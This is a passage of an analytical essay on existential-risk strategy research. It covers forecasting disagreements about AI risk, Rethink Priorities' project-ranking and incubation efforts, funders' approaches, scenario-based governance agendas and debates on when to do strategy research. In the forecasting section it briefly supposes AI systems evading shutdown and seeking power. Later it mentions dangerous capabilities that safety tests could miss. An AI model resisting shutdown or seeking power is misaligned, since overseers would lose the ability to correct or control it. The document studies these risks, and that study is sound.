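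There is already some reason to doubt that participants would update as they predict. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly change their estimates, yet several lowered them within two months because policymakers had started to pay attention.

Even AI's progress at forecasting, the subject of another crux, is disputed. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected to FRI's summary of when superforecasters expected AI to overtake them on FRI's benchmark. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems on one live leaderboard. In four quarterly comparisons, the AI systems' average deficit went from 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 to 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. The review also treats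 claims of parity as unreliable when they rely on questions whose answers were already known, because those answers can leak into the test.

### When people reason differently

Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that much of the disagreement wasn't about AI. Sceptics usually started from how slowly the world changes and how often long chains of argument about the future fail. Concerned participants compared AI to humans, whose arrival often led to the extinction of less intelligent species. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would end, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

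One concerned participant, Teshi, noticed that the sceptics multiplied the probabilities of things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned side multiplied the probabilities of things that must all go right for it to survive. To use invented numbers, if a sceptic thinks six things must go wrong and gives each a 30% chance if the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. If a concerned person thinks four things must go right and gives each an 80% chance, the probability of survival is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the risk is 59%.

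Suppose the sceptic learns that one of the six things has definitely gone wrong, and the concerned person learns that one of the four things has definitely gone right. The sceptic's estimate of the risk rises only to 0.24%, and the concerned person's falls only to 49%. Both have moved considerably towards each other, but they are still far from agreement. They differ mainly in what they assume will happen by default, and no single event in the chain can test that.

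Several cruxes together might close more of the gap. If each independently closed 5% of what remained, it would take about 14 to halve it. But most of the cruxes were weaker than that, and many overlapped. For example, evidence that AI can evade shutdown is also evidence that it will seek power. FRI didn't ask people how they would respond to several surprising events at once, so the combined effect could be smaller or larger than this calculation suggests.

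People may also interpret the same question in different ways. Asked whether an AI will resist shutdown, a sceptic may picture some technicality in a laboratory, while a concerned person may picture a system holding out against a government. They would then give different forecasts, and would discover that they had meant different things only when something happened.

When people build their models from different parts, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that each person could borrow the other's structure and fill in their own probabilities. A sceptic would estimate the probability of each of the four conditions for survival, and a concerned person would do the same for each of the six failures. If the sceptic's answers imply a much higher risk than before, they have found an inconsistency in their own beliefs, which they can work on without waiting until 2030.

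Some of the disagreement also shrinks when forecasts cover a longer period. FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The median sceptic thought there was a 30% chance of at least one of these in the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant 40%, a result that 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlighted. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of such an outcome before 2100 and added little for later centuries. The sceptics gave 7.6% for the period before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that.

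No one has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, and many of the outcomes in the list would not be existential catastrophes. But existential security depends on the total risk over all time, so a sceptic with these beliefs has nearly as much reason as a concerned person to doubt that humanity is on course to achieve it. The two disagree about how soon the danger will come, which affects whether to build lasting institutions or rush to prevent a disaster in the next few decades.

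People who disagree about the risk from AI may not need to agree on its probability. One sceptic said that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If so, the question that would most change their estimates isn't a crux for government policy. Other choices, such as whether to stop developing AI altogether, could still depend on the answer.

### Asking people what to fund

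A more direct way to find the disagreements that affect decisions is to ask people about the decisions. Max Räuker and Michael Aird did this in October and November 2022 with Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which they announced in March 2023. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, carried out the project for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Räuker and Aird approached 229 people they believed were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, and 107 replied.

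Räuker and Aird asked these people for their "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity could manage transformative AI and get lasting good results. They also asked how respondents would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals, which are more specific than reducing the existential risk from AI accidents but less specific than a particular project. Räuker and Aird hoped the results would make people aware of more options and help them decide which ones deserved further study.

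For finding cruxes, the spread of opinions about a goal matters more than the average, as it did with the ten experts split between 1% and 41%. A goal that half the respondents strongly favour and half think harmful is much more worth investigating than one that everybody mildly favours. But Rethink Priorities shares the summary of results only on request, under a policy on what recipients may pass on. There is therefore no public record of which goals united the respondents and which divided them, and critics can't easily check what any funder has concluded from the answers.

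The answers would also need careful interpretation, because the respondents already shared a longtermist outlook and 122 of the people approached didn't reply. The survey predates the release of GPT-4, which changed some people's expectations about regulation within weeks. Open Philanthropy also funded *Roots of Disagreement* and *Conditional Trees*, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. Agreement between these three projects may partly come from one funder's choice of questions and people.

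A rating doesn't show the reason behind it. One person might oppose a goal because they think it would fail, and another because they think it would succeed and make things worse. To find the crux, a researcher would have to go back to them and ask what they would need to learn to change their rating, which is how double crux begins.

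## How have organisations gone from maps to projects?

While Räuker and Aird were asking people what they would fund, some of their colleagues at Rethink Priorities were trying to get new projects started. The organisation set up a General Longtermism team in early 2022 and renamed it the Existential Security team in 2023. The team collected hundreds of ideas, ranked them and looked for people to carry out the best ones. Both of its leaders wrote about how this went, including what went badly.

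### The search for megaprojects

Linch Zhang, the team's first leader, reviewed its work for Rethink Priorities at the end of 2022. The team's main aim had been to help create "megaprojects", each able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on reducing existential risk. Its second aim was strategic clarity, meaning a better idea of which intermediate goals to pursue and which to avoid. By the end of November, the team had done 54.5 person-months of research, equivalent to about five people working full-time, and had spent about $721,000.

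The team did not keep to these aims for long. It found small projects that seemed cost-effective much more easily than large ones, and some members preferred working on them. It also took up research questions as they came along instead of working steadily on intermediate goals. (Räuker left the team in May 2022 to work on AI governance, where he and Aird ran their survey of such goals.) Technology shares had already fallen when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose Future Fund had been giving money to longtermist projects, collapsed in November. Zhang guessed that the money available to effective altruism had halved twice since the start of the year, so there was much less point in planning projects that would need hundreds of millions.

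Zhang's favourite project shows how quickly a ranking can go out of date. For years he had been keen on shelters that would help people survive a global catastrophe, and he recommended grants to two people who might work on them. By the end of 2022 he thought that building full shelters was no longer worth the money, for two reasons unrelated to how well a shelter would work: less funding was available, and he now expected advanced AI relatively soon.

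The projects the team did start in 2022 are weak evidence for its ranking method. Renan Araujo, one of the researchers, co-founded Condor Camp, which looks for talented Brazilian students who might work on longtermist causes. It held a pilot workshop for 13 students in Peru, some of whom later founded the country's first university group on AI safety. But in a strategy posted on the EA Forum in 2023, the team lists Condor Camp and the work on shelters, nanotechnology and indoor air quality as examples of responding flexibly to opportunities. The workshop also took place before the team finished its ranking model.

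Zhang was careful to call such results "outputs and outcomes" rather than impact. He thought that any real effect on existential risk would come almost entirely after 2022 and would depend on a lot of further work.

### From 300 ideas to 20

The team ranked ideas twice, both times quickly. Zhang described his account of the first attempt as a clean retelling of a messy process.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
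|---|---|---|
| Starting list | A few hundred ideas | About 300 ideas, four-fifths of them from outside the team |
| First cut | Dropped duplicates and vague, unscalable or clearly weak ideas, leaving just over 100 | Scored the ideas at about two minutes each |
| Criteria | Impact at scale, tractability, downside risk, cost, the team's own advantage | Impact, cost, downside risk, pilotability, neglectedness |
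| Closer study | 13 "speedruns" of about ten hours each | About half an hour on each of the top 30, with advice from specialists |
| Published result | A rough list of titles and several of the speedruns | Descriptions of 20 projects |

*Existential Security Incubation*, the team's page for would-be founders, is the source for the 2023 criteria. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* doesn't define them, but pilotability presumably means how easily someone could try an idea on a small scale first. Both years' scores went into a weighted factor model, which multiplies an idea's score on each criterion by the weight of that criterion and adds up the results. Here is an example with invented weights and scores, where 5 is always the best score:

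| Criterion | Weight | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 40% | 5 | 3 |
| Cost | 15% | 3 | 4 |
| Downside risk | 20% | 1 | 4 |
| Pilotability | 10% | 3 | 4 |
| Neglectedness | 15% | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **3.70** | **3.45** |

Project A wins, but moving ten percentage points of weight from impact to downside risk puts Project B ahead, 3.55 to 3.30. Nobody can say which weights are correct, so the order doesn't mean much when two totals are this close. In 2022 the team also looked at how much its members' scores differed, and picked some ideas for further study because people disagreed about them. That was sensible, since a ten-hour study is more likely to change someone's mind about a disputed idea than about one that everybody likes.

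Adding up the scores creates a worse problem with downside risk. Suppose Project A is as likely to do harm as to do an equal amount of good. Its expected value is then zero, however cheap or neglected it is. But in a weighted sum, a high score for neglectedness can offset a serious danger. It would be better to multiply the impact by (1 − 2*q*), where *q* is the chance that the project does harm, as in the earlier model of undiscovered reversals.

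Rethink Priorities left confidential, sensitive and particularly risky ideas off the list it published in 2023, and attached warnings to several that remained. Coordination between AI companies was one of the team's five favourite ideas, but the team wanted only a few well-placed people to attempt it, because extra people could easily make coordination harder. The others were better security at AI companies, attracting people to AI policy, helping researchers move from making AI more capable to making it safer, and finding buyers for technologies that protect against pandemics. Four of the five concerned AI, which follows fairly directly from the team's stated assumption that AI accounts for a large majority of existential risk.

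The exercise took about 100 hours, or an average of 20 minutes per idea. The team estimated that after another five to ten hours of study, it would have about a 40% chance of dropping any given idea on the list, which was roughly the rate in 2022. So it should have expected to drop about eight of the 20. If the five favourites were as likely to be dropped as the others, and their chances were independent, the probability of keeping all five was about 8%.

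This further study of every idea on the list would have taken 100 to 200 hours, at least as long as making the list. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend before starting an organisation. The researchers also expected that they had underrated some of the ideas they left out. Spending ten hours on each of a few randomly chosen rejects would have given them a rough estimate of how many good projects they were rejecting in the first two minutes.

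### One founding team

Ben Snodin took over from Zhang in 2023. In the plan on the EA Forum, he allocated 65% of the team's time from April to October to helping people launch longtermist projects, 25% to research on strategic clarity and 10% to unexpected opportunities. After three months of considering alternatives, every member had picked launching projects as their first choice. The strategy research would wait until the second half of the year and begin with questions about what kind of effective altruism movement to build.

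In June, a month after publishing the plan, the team dropped the strategy research before it had begun, along with the time set aside for unexpected opportunities. It also limited itself to AI projects. Snodin explained that the team was small, that launching projects was ambitious enough by itself, and that most of the best ideas so far were about AI. Zhang continued his own strategy research, but the rest of the team chose to act on the strategic understanding it already had.

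Snodin published his reflections on the results at the end of the year and warned that he had low confidence in most of them. Between April and December, the team and some of its colleagues put about 2.5 person-years into the programme. They started with about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, looked for founders for four and found one founding team. They also ran an AI advocacy project themselves that came out of the same research. They had originally aimed to launch one promising project by the end of October, so they were about two months late.

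The project that found founders was a version of one of the published top five, attracting people to AI policy. Rethink Priorities advertised for someone to start a programme for university students, which might include policy competitions or retreats and would begin with a cheap pilot. It chose Coby Joseph, who had founded a charity at university, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who had worked at a start-up. They were to spend four to six months from January 2024 designing and running the pilot, according to *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US* on Manifund, a website through which donors fund such projects.

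The pilot's first $25,000 on that site came from Araujo, who had been on the team that proposed the project and was going to help oversee it. He disclosed this and argued that other groups could learn from an experiment in hiring founders for an existing idea, but his grant isn't independent evidence that the idea was good. Saxena later became co-director of the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which works on AI law and policy and appears to have grown out of the pilot. Open Philanthropy's *The Vista Institute for AI Policy* records a grant of $846,265 for the institute's running costs and for building up the field. This grant is better evidence because it came from a large outside funder.

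The team's process therefore led to an organisation that probably wouldn't have existed in this form without it. It's much less clear that the ranking was responsible. The team already knew about several AI policy fellowships, so it might have reached the same idea by talking to a few people. None of this shows that the choice was a good one. To find that out, someone would have to check whether the programme's students were more likely to enter policy jobs than similar students who had just missed a place, and then what they did in those jobs. Araujo's own funding proposal for the pilot listed little or negative impact among the main ways the project could fail.

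The cost is also uncertain. At the team's average cost in 2022, 2.5 person-years would come to about $400,000, on top of a starting fund of about $65,000 for the new project. Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $1.1 million on existential security in 2023, a tenth of its expected total of about $11.4 million, but that figure includes other work. By either estimate, most of the money went on research and searching rather than the project itself.

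### Why the team stopped launching projects

Snodin estimated that five full-time people with similar skills could launch about two projects a year, but the team stopped looking for outside founders as its default approach. His first reason was that funding was much harder to find than he had expected, even allowing for the events of 2022. A new organisation does less good when it has to compete with existing ones for the same limited funding.

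Some funders also doubted whether this kind of work was useful. They weren't sure that the field needed more projects rather than better ones, or that handing founders an idea worked as well as letting them find their own. They also wondered whether this team, whose members had one to five years' experience working on existential risk, was the right one to find exceptional founders.

Choosing AI had also made the search harder. Founders needed to know the field and be strongly motivated to avoid catastrophe, because so many of the projects could do harm. The team had first hoped to attract experienced entrepreneurs with no background in the field, but they were usually a poor fit. Many ideas didn't need a new organisation because an existing one could take them on. A commenter on Snodin's post thought that large think tanks, which already have staff, money and a reputation, were better placed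 to do so.

Snodin had also come to doubt the weighted factor model. He recalled that the scores hadn't differed much from the team's first intuitions, and that its members had scored the projects without understanding them very well. The agreement is little evidence that the scores were right, because both the scores and the intuitions came from the same people after very little study. He thought the team should have spent the time understanding the views of leading people in AI safety, or learning about one area, such as American AI policy, before thinking of projects for it.

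He recognised that relying on leading figures could encourage groupthink but believed that their knowledge of the field outweighed this risk. Perhaps it does for practical questions, such as whether anyone is already working on something. At least once, Snodin's team had checked an area fairly thoroughly and only later found that it was crowded. It is less obvious that the leading figures' knowledge outweighs the risk when choosing which goals to pursue. If they all share a mistake, consulting more of them won't reveal it, and the published list already relied heavily on this community.

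*Existential Security Incubation* advertised a record of launching "and/or supporting" successful projects, naming Condor Camp, Successif, Epoch and ERA. Successif began as Pathfinder, a careers project that Snodin had co-founded in 2022. But an organisation can support a project by handling its payroll, which isn't evidence that it can pick good ideas. The page's evidence for Condor Camp was a testimonial from the camp's own director. One of the team's 20 listed ideas was an independent group to evaluate past longtermist grants. Such a group could also have helped to judge the list.

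### A funder without a trusted list

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had far more money to spend on AI governance. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its grants in this area, thought there were few intermediate goals anyone could be confident about. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he gave the example of stricter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might make a catastrophe less likely, or might make one more likely by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

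Open Philanthropy made grants anyway. It paid for research into how AI might develop and which goals would help, and for training and advice that could be useful under many answers to those questions. It had given $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. This approach avoids relying on one policy, but it leaves some uncertainty about whether the grants will help or harm, because somebody still has to choose policies and a better-staffed field could push harder for a bad one.

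Muehlhauser also expected such questions to take much longer than the Existential Security team did. He found that he seldom learned much about strategy from a single short paper, and learned more from detailed projects of one to five person-years. One person-year is about 18 times the time the team spent on all 300 of its ideas. A critic objected that research normally advances through short papers that others can check and build on. Muehlhauser agreed that this was possible in principle, but thought it rarely worked unless one author or team carried the knowledge from each paper to the next.

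The clearest case of research changing Open Philanthropy's grants comes from animal welfare. Muehlhauser wrote a long report on which animals are likely to be conscious, and it helped the funder decide to extend its grants to fish. Finding out whether those grants helped is a separate task, which would require looking at fish farms. Existential risk has nothing comparable to inspect, so even a funder that kept perfect records of its reasons would have trouble telling whether its grants had helped.

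### Sorting plans by scenario

All the ideas on the Existential Security team's list were ranked together, although some suit very different futures. Better technology for monitoring who is training large AI systems would matter most if governments agreed to restrict AI. Ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs would be useful with or without such an agreement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitoring project is worth 10 if governments agree to restrict AI and 1 if they don't, while the lamps are worth 3 in both cases. If the chance of an agreement is *p*, the monitoring project's expected value is 10*p* + (1 − *p*), which is more than 3 when *p* is above about 22%. A donor who puts *p* at 10% should therefore buy lamps and one who puts it at 40% should fund monitoring, but readers can't see this disagreement if each project gets only a single score.

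Convergence Analysis, the group for which Aird compiled his tree of questions, has since worked on this kind of problem. In its review of 2024, Convergence said that few people in AI governance had stated a theory of victory. It had proposed three in June that year: an international moratorium on AI, oversight by an "AI Leviathan", and defensive acceleration (speeding up protective technologies). A moratorium needs governments to cooperate, whereas a company could start work on a protective technology right away. Convergence also studied how well prepared the world was for the best and worst cases.

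To show that the work had been useful, Convergence cited praise from other researchers, readers' interest online, a follow-up analysis written with Sammy Martin of Polaris Ventures, and a conference presentation. People evidently read the work, but Convergence could also have tested whether it changed any decisions by asking a few grantmakers to divide an imaginary budget before and after reading it. Few organisations seem to collect such evidence, though it would take very little effort.

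In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, published Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The paper sorts strategies into four scenarios and lists research questions for each. In the first, countries build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI, and later use it to halt frontier development. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In the third, the world is lightly regulated, much as it is now. In the fourth, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher favour the first.

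Convergence's theories describe ways for things to go well, while MIRI's scenarios also cover situations that nobody wants but the world could drift into. MIRI's scenarios are therefore more useful to a small organisation, which can't choose between an international halt and an American race but can prepare for either. It can also look for questions that matter in more than one scenario, such as how to detect a secret AI project. Countries would need to know this to enforce a halt and to make threats of sabotage credible. But a research agenda can only direct people to such questions. MIRI prefers a halt because it thinks the present course will probably end in catastrophe. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study would reject that view, so they would disagree with MIRI before considering the agenda's questions.

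Forethought instead chose its topics by asking which decisions people would have to make if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, lists these decisions, including how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, how to govern resources in space and how to treat digital minds. By 2026, in their work on better futures, Forethought's researchers were also arguing that reducing existential risk shouldn't be the only aim. Their map had changed what they studied, which is a real decision for a research organisation, but one that is easier to change than a government's policy or a foundation's budget.

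The Existential Security team also published a proposal for a project to make better maps, which Rethink Priorities lists as a scenario analysis group for AI safety strategy.

### When the mapmakers move on

By the end of 2023, Araujo and his colleague Jam Kraprayoon were working for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS's *Governance* describes it as fiscally sponsored by Rethink Priorities, which means that an established charity provides the legal home and handles the money. When a reader asked why nobody was listed under existential security any more, Rethink Priorities replied that the former team members were working "under a new banner". The organisation still supported more than 50 people on AI projects, mostly outside its own research teams.

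Two Oxford institutes behind much of the work in this field have closed. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed and where Ord worked, shut in April 2024. By its own account, it had growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The Global Priorities Institute closed in 2025. An institute can close because of its relations with a university, or a team because of a bad year for fundraising, even if nobody has found a mistake in its research.

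Research can continue if someone takes it with them to a new organisation. When Snodin moved from the Future of Humanity Institute to Rethink Priorities, his new employer let him spend his first months finishing a study of nanotechnology strategy that he had begun at Oxford. He and Marie Buhl, who did much of the team's ranking, then compiled a database of sources for anyone who takes up the subject next.

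## Should strategy research come before action?

The Existential Security team dropped its strategy research so that it could launch projects. Convergence Analysis, by contrast, started from the view that the field didn't yet know enough to choose projects well. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson gave the reasons in a 2019 EA Forum post, *A case for strategy research*. They had an interest in the conclusion, since they wrote the post partly to explain why Convergence should exist and asked donors to fund more organisations like it, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

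### The case for mapping first

They define strategy research as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal, and place it in a chain of levels, each of which depends on the one above it.

| Level | What people do there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values research | Decide what matters | Choosing between minimising existential risk and minimising the suffering of farm animals |
| Strategy research | Work out how best to achieve the goal | Dividing resources between risks according to their size and timing |
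| Tactics research | Work out how to carry out the plan | Finding ways to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI |
| Implementation | Carry it out | Trying to change the minds of officials, or building up a research team |

Two other kinds of research support every level. Informing research finds out what the world is like, and improvement research develops better methods.

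Suppose someone reads that a laboratory has found a better way to synthesize genes. If they have a strategy, they can treat this as more than a piece of news and ask which risks the method affects, what might follow, and how they should respond.

People who skip strategy research still follow some strategy, usually one they have never examined. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of trying to persuade influential people of anything that seems important. In a new field, rules of thumb like this are often wrong because nobody has tested them. An enthusiast who approaches the wrong policymakers, or makes the case badly, could make a government less likely to take existential risk seriously, and the damage may be hard to reverse.

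They argue that strategy research is less likely to cause such harm directly, because its advice is general and several steps away from action, which leaves more time to catch mistakes. This argument is only partly convincing. A mistaken strategy can spoil every project that relies on it, rather than the single project a mistaken tactic might spoil, and the people running those projects may never check the strategy again.

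### Slow at both ends

This doesn't mean that strategy research must be finished before anyone acts. Rozendal and colleagues expect the total value of research at each level to follow an S-curve. Progress is slow at first because the level above isn't settled, so researchers work on questions that turn out not to matter. The problems are also vague and tangled, and researchers have to work out which are central. Later, each answer suggests new questions, fewer projects are wasted, and progress speeds up. It slows again once the big questions have been answered or found intractable, and by then extra money does more good at the level below.

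Their rule of thumb is to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information", which in 2019 they thought was strategy. They would still have kept some moral philosophers at work and funded some work on tactics and implementation, because people have specialised skills and trying a tactic can clear up a strategic question.

The post gives no equation for the curve, but a standard one shows a difficulty with using it. Let *x* be the number of equal instalments of funding and *V* the total value of the research:

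*V* = 100 / (1 + e⁵⁻ˣ)

The first instalment of strategy research adds 1.1 units of value, the second 2.9 and the third 7.2. The fifth and sixth add 23 each, after which the gains shrink until the tenth adds only 1.1. A funder who pays for a year of strategy research and gets very little can't tell from that result whether the field has barely started or has nearly finished. The next four instalments will add 48 units if that was the first, but less than one if it was the tenth.

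The funder would have to watch the results for several years to see whether they were improving. Until then, a supporter could always explain poor results by saying that the field is young.

### What would weaken the case

Rozendal and colleagues acknowledge three conditions that could weaken the argument for doing strategy research first. One is that there may not be enough time. If human-level AI is coming soon, acting on the current best guess may be better than building a strategy from the top down. They are reluctant to assume this, because hurried actions such as raising the alarm without nuance can do lasting damage, and because many promising strategies can reduce risk only in the medium or long term.

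Enough may also be known already, with too few people willing and able to act on it. Lobbying would then be a better use of money than more research. Finally, other people may act before the research is done. If a government is about to adopt a premature AI policy that would be hard to undo, it may be worth stepping in to limit the damage, even if everyone would have done better to wait.

The post does not resolve these conditions, although any one of them could reverse its conclusion for a particular organisation. For example, when governments began to take notice of AI in 2023, a group still comparing goals could not take advantage of their interest the way a group with a well-tested proposal could.

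Strategy research can also do harm. Researchers looking for dangers may discover new ones, and publishing them could inspire someone to exploit them. Publishing a plan can help opponents block it. Bad research confuses people and makes good research harder to find. Researchers might also exaggerate how uncertain everything is, which would hold back careful people and let careless ones take the lead. *A case for strategy research* carries this last risk, as does any article that urges people to think for longer.

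Strategy research may also waste money and talent, and Rozendal and colleagues concede that it is hard to trace consequences back to a particular project even after it has finished. This weakens their claim that strategy research corrects itself because it includes asking whether to continue. If nobody can trace the effects of the research, researchers have little evidence for answering that question.

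### Max Daniel's reply

Max Daniel, who later co-authored the paper on humanity's three lines of defence, agreed in the comments that there was a lot of strategic uncertainty but doubted that more strategy research would reduce it much. He admitted that he had thought about the post for only a minute, though about the wider issue for much longer, and that he was mostly stating his view rather than arguing for it. Even so, his reply contains a serious case against mapping first.

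Rozendal and colleagues described insight as flowing mainly downwards, from values to action. Daniel thought insight came from going back and forth between the levels. In his view, strategy research that drew on neither tactics nor data could be useful only to a very limited extent, and people working on existential risk had already done most of what was useful. He granted that it had produced valuable insights, such as the finding that humans cause far more existential risk than nature does. But institutions such as the Future of Humanity Institute had put a lot of resources into such research, and if more of it were still highly valuable, he would have expected to be able to name more specific results from the previous five years.

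He thought most of the remaining questions were intractable or required close knowledge of a particular setting, perhaps including an organisation's internal information. He was excited about research that would immediately help Open Philanthropy divide its money, but pessimistic about outsiders considering in the abstract how to divide resources between risks.

Daniel also disputed that contact with the world is too risky at this stage, arguing that people can learn a lot by studying past cases, interviewing officials or working in government without recommending anything. Rozendal accepted this, and said the post's warning should have been against "affecting" or "changing" the environment, not against interacting with it. If people can safely learn from institutions before they have a strategy, the danger of uninformed action is not a reason to limit themselves to desk research.

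Daniel listed some "easy wins" he would prefer. He wanted better data on the inputs and outputs of AI research, a list of AI milestones for people to forecast, and interviews with American officials about how they understood AI. He also wanted accessible summaries of why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did, and of which properties of AI matter most for economic growth. He thought he could come up with 10 to 100 such projects, and said he would pay significant amounts for answers he could trust.

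He expected the work that reduces strategic uncertainty to look more like executives debating their company's plans than like Newton working out his mechanics. Rozendal replied that a company can use profit to judge whether its strategy is working, while organisations that work on existential risk have no comparable measure. That is true, but it doesn't favour doing research before acting. Without feedback, researchers need to reason more carefully, but they are also less likely to notice when their reasoning has gone wrong.

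Kristoffersson agreed that strategy research would be useless without any data or tactics, but thought a fairly small amount would be enough. By then they disagreed mainly about how much was left to find. Daniel believed there were many more crucial considerations, but was sceptical that anyone could reliably find them this way. He told Kristoffersson that their predictions differed, and that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do so, but said foundational research might take longer.

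### Scoring the prediction

Neither of them said what would count as valuable. A fair test would look for a result that appeared after 2019, came mainly from reasoning about public material, and greatly changed the value of a goal people were already pursuing. The result should also have survived criticism and, ideally, led somebody to change their budget. Because Daniel said "reliably", one lucky discovery in decades of work wouldn't refute him.

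Thorstad probably comes closest. His 2022 argument that pessimism about risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it required only algebra and other people's existing model, with no new data. But the argument is more about whether existential risk deserves priority over other causes than about how to reduce it, so Daniel could reasonably say that it belongs partly to values research. It is also unclear whether the argument has redirected any money.

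Forethought's work on better futures is another candidate from desk research, but it passes only the weaker test of changing what Forethought itself studies. Convergence had the greatest need to show results. Aird's question tree and the later theories of victory organised ideas that were hard to find in one place, but neither overturned a widely held conclusion.

A lot of useful work has been the kind Daniel recommended, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of AI milestones and its interviews with experts. Snodin's second thoughts about how his team ranked projects also suggest that this kind of work is valuable.

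James Tillman's essay in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (2026) shows how technical knowledge can lead to a strategic point. AI models often do better when they use more computing power on a task. Tillman distinguishes models that benefit only up to the amount they used per task in training from models that keep improving far beyond it, an ability he calls "compute extrapolation". His baseline is an amount of computing power per task, set so that 99% of the computing power used in training goes to tasks that use that amount or less. If using 100 or 10,000 times the baseline still helps, a company can concentrate enormous resources on one important problem without having trained its model on many equally demanding ones. Safety tests also become less reassuring, because a model that fails a dangerous task with a modest amount of computing power might succeed with a huge amount.

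An organisation that relied on such tests might need to change its plans, and it could hardly have learned this by thinking about existential risk in general. Tillman had to know how companies train models, and he draws on measurements of AI progress from the research group Epoch, the sort of data Daniel had asked for. He also says outsiders mostly can't see the distinction, because they don't know how much computing power companies use per task in training. This fits Daniel's view that many of the remaining questions need inside knowledge.

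A single good result from desk research would show that there were still results to find, but not that people can find them reliably. Daniel's scepticism about reliability has held up fairly well. His view that few results remain is flawed, though, because new technologies create new strategic questions. Some of the questions Forethought now works on would hardly have made sense in 2019.

The financial test is easier to pass. At Rethink Priorities' average cost in 2022, five researchers working for four years would cost about $3.2 million. If they found a single consideration that made a $100 million budget 5% more effective, the gain would exceed their cost. But the funder would have to act on it, and none of these examples of desk research clearly led a funder to do so.

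### When an hour of work is worth most

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), considers why the same work can be worth much more in one year than in another. One reason to wait is that people see distant threats less clearly than close ones. Someone might spend ten years making a particular kind of AI safer and then learn that another risk was more important, that policy would have worked better, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

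Four other effects favour starting early:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is training the wrong specialists, it gains more by finding out this year than in ten years' time.
- **Self-improvement.** A person who gets a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who gets it at 50, and an organisation benefits in the same way from becoming more efficient or less likely to collapse.
- **Growth.** People can invest money or recruit others, who may recruit more people in turn.
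- **Serial depth.** Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, and some research also has to happen in order.

Ord was least certain about serial depth, because business examples suggested that it required a head start of only a couple of years.

Ord concluded that people should first concentrate on choosing a direction and building capacity, and leave most of the targeted work on specific risks until later. Money, political influence and committed supporters are worth acquiring early because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early would have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while an hour spent on growth or on choosing a better direction could be worth ten times as much. On those figures, the best and worst uses of an hour today differ by a factor of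 100. These are rough judgements, but even a much smaller difference would matter.

He allowed exceptions for early specialist work that helps people find out whether a risk is credible, gives the subject academic respectability, or keeps supporters interested. These are reasons to do a little targeted research to help set the course, which is close to Daniel's point about learning from tactics.

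In 2014 Ord could cite a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. That left 25 to 35 years. If a movement grows by 20% a year, one recruit becomes about 95 after 25 years but only 2.5 after five. A two-year study can redirect 28 of the next 30 years of work, but only three of the next five. So if AI arrives soon, growth and course setting lose much of their advantage. Targeted work becomes more valuable because the danger is closer and people can study real systems instead of imagined ones, and any work that has to happen in stages should start immediately.

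Nobody knows which case we are in. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work that allows for this uncertainty. If five and 25 years are equally likely, the average multiplier from 20% annual growth is about 49, nearly all of it from the longer period. A movement that looked only at this average would do nothing but recruit, and would be unprepared if AI transformed the world in five years. Ord also warned that growth levels off once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest, so the real average would be lower.

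Governments can prepare for several possible futures. In issue 473 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark describes a paper from the think tank RAND that recommends the United States spend money now to keep its options open, because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown.

### Research that may soon be cheaper

Fast AI progress leaves less time for strategy research to prove useful, but it may also make the research easier to do. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, calls AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk and argues that some AI applications could also help humanity deal with that risk. These applications include forecasting and fact-checking tools, systems for negotiating agreements and verifying treaties, and tools for particular dangers, such as automated AI safety research or screening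 for pandemic pathogens.

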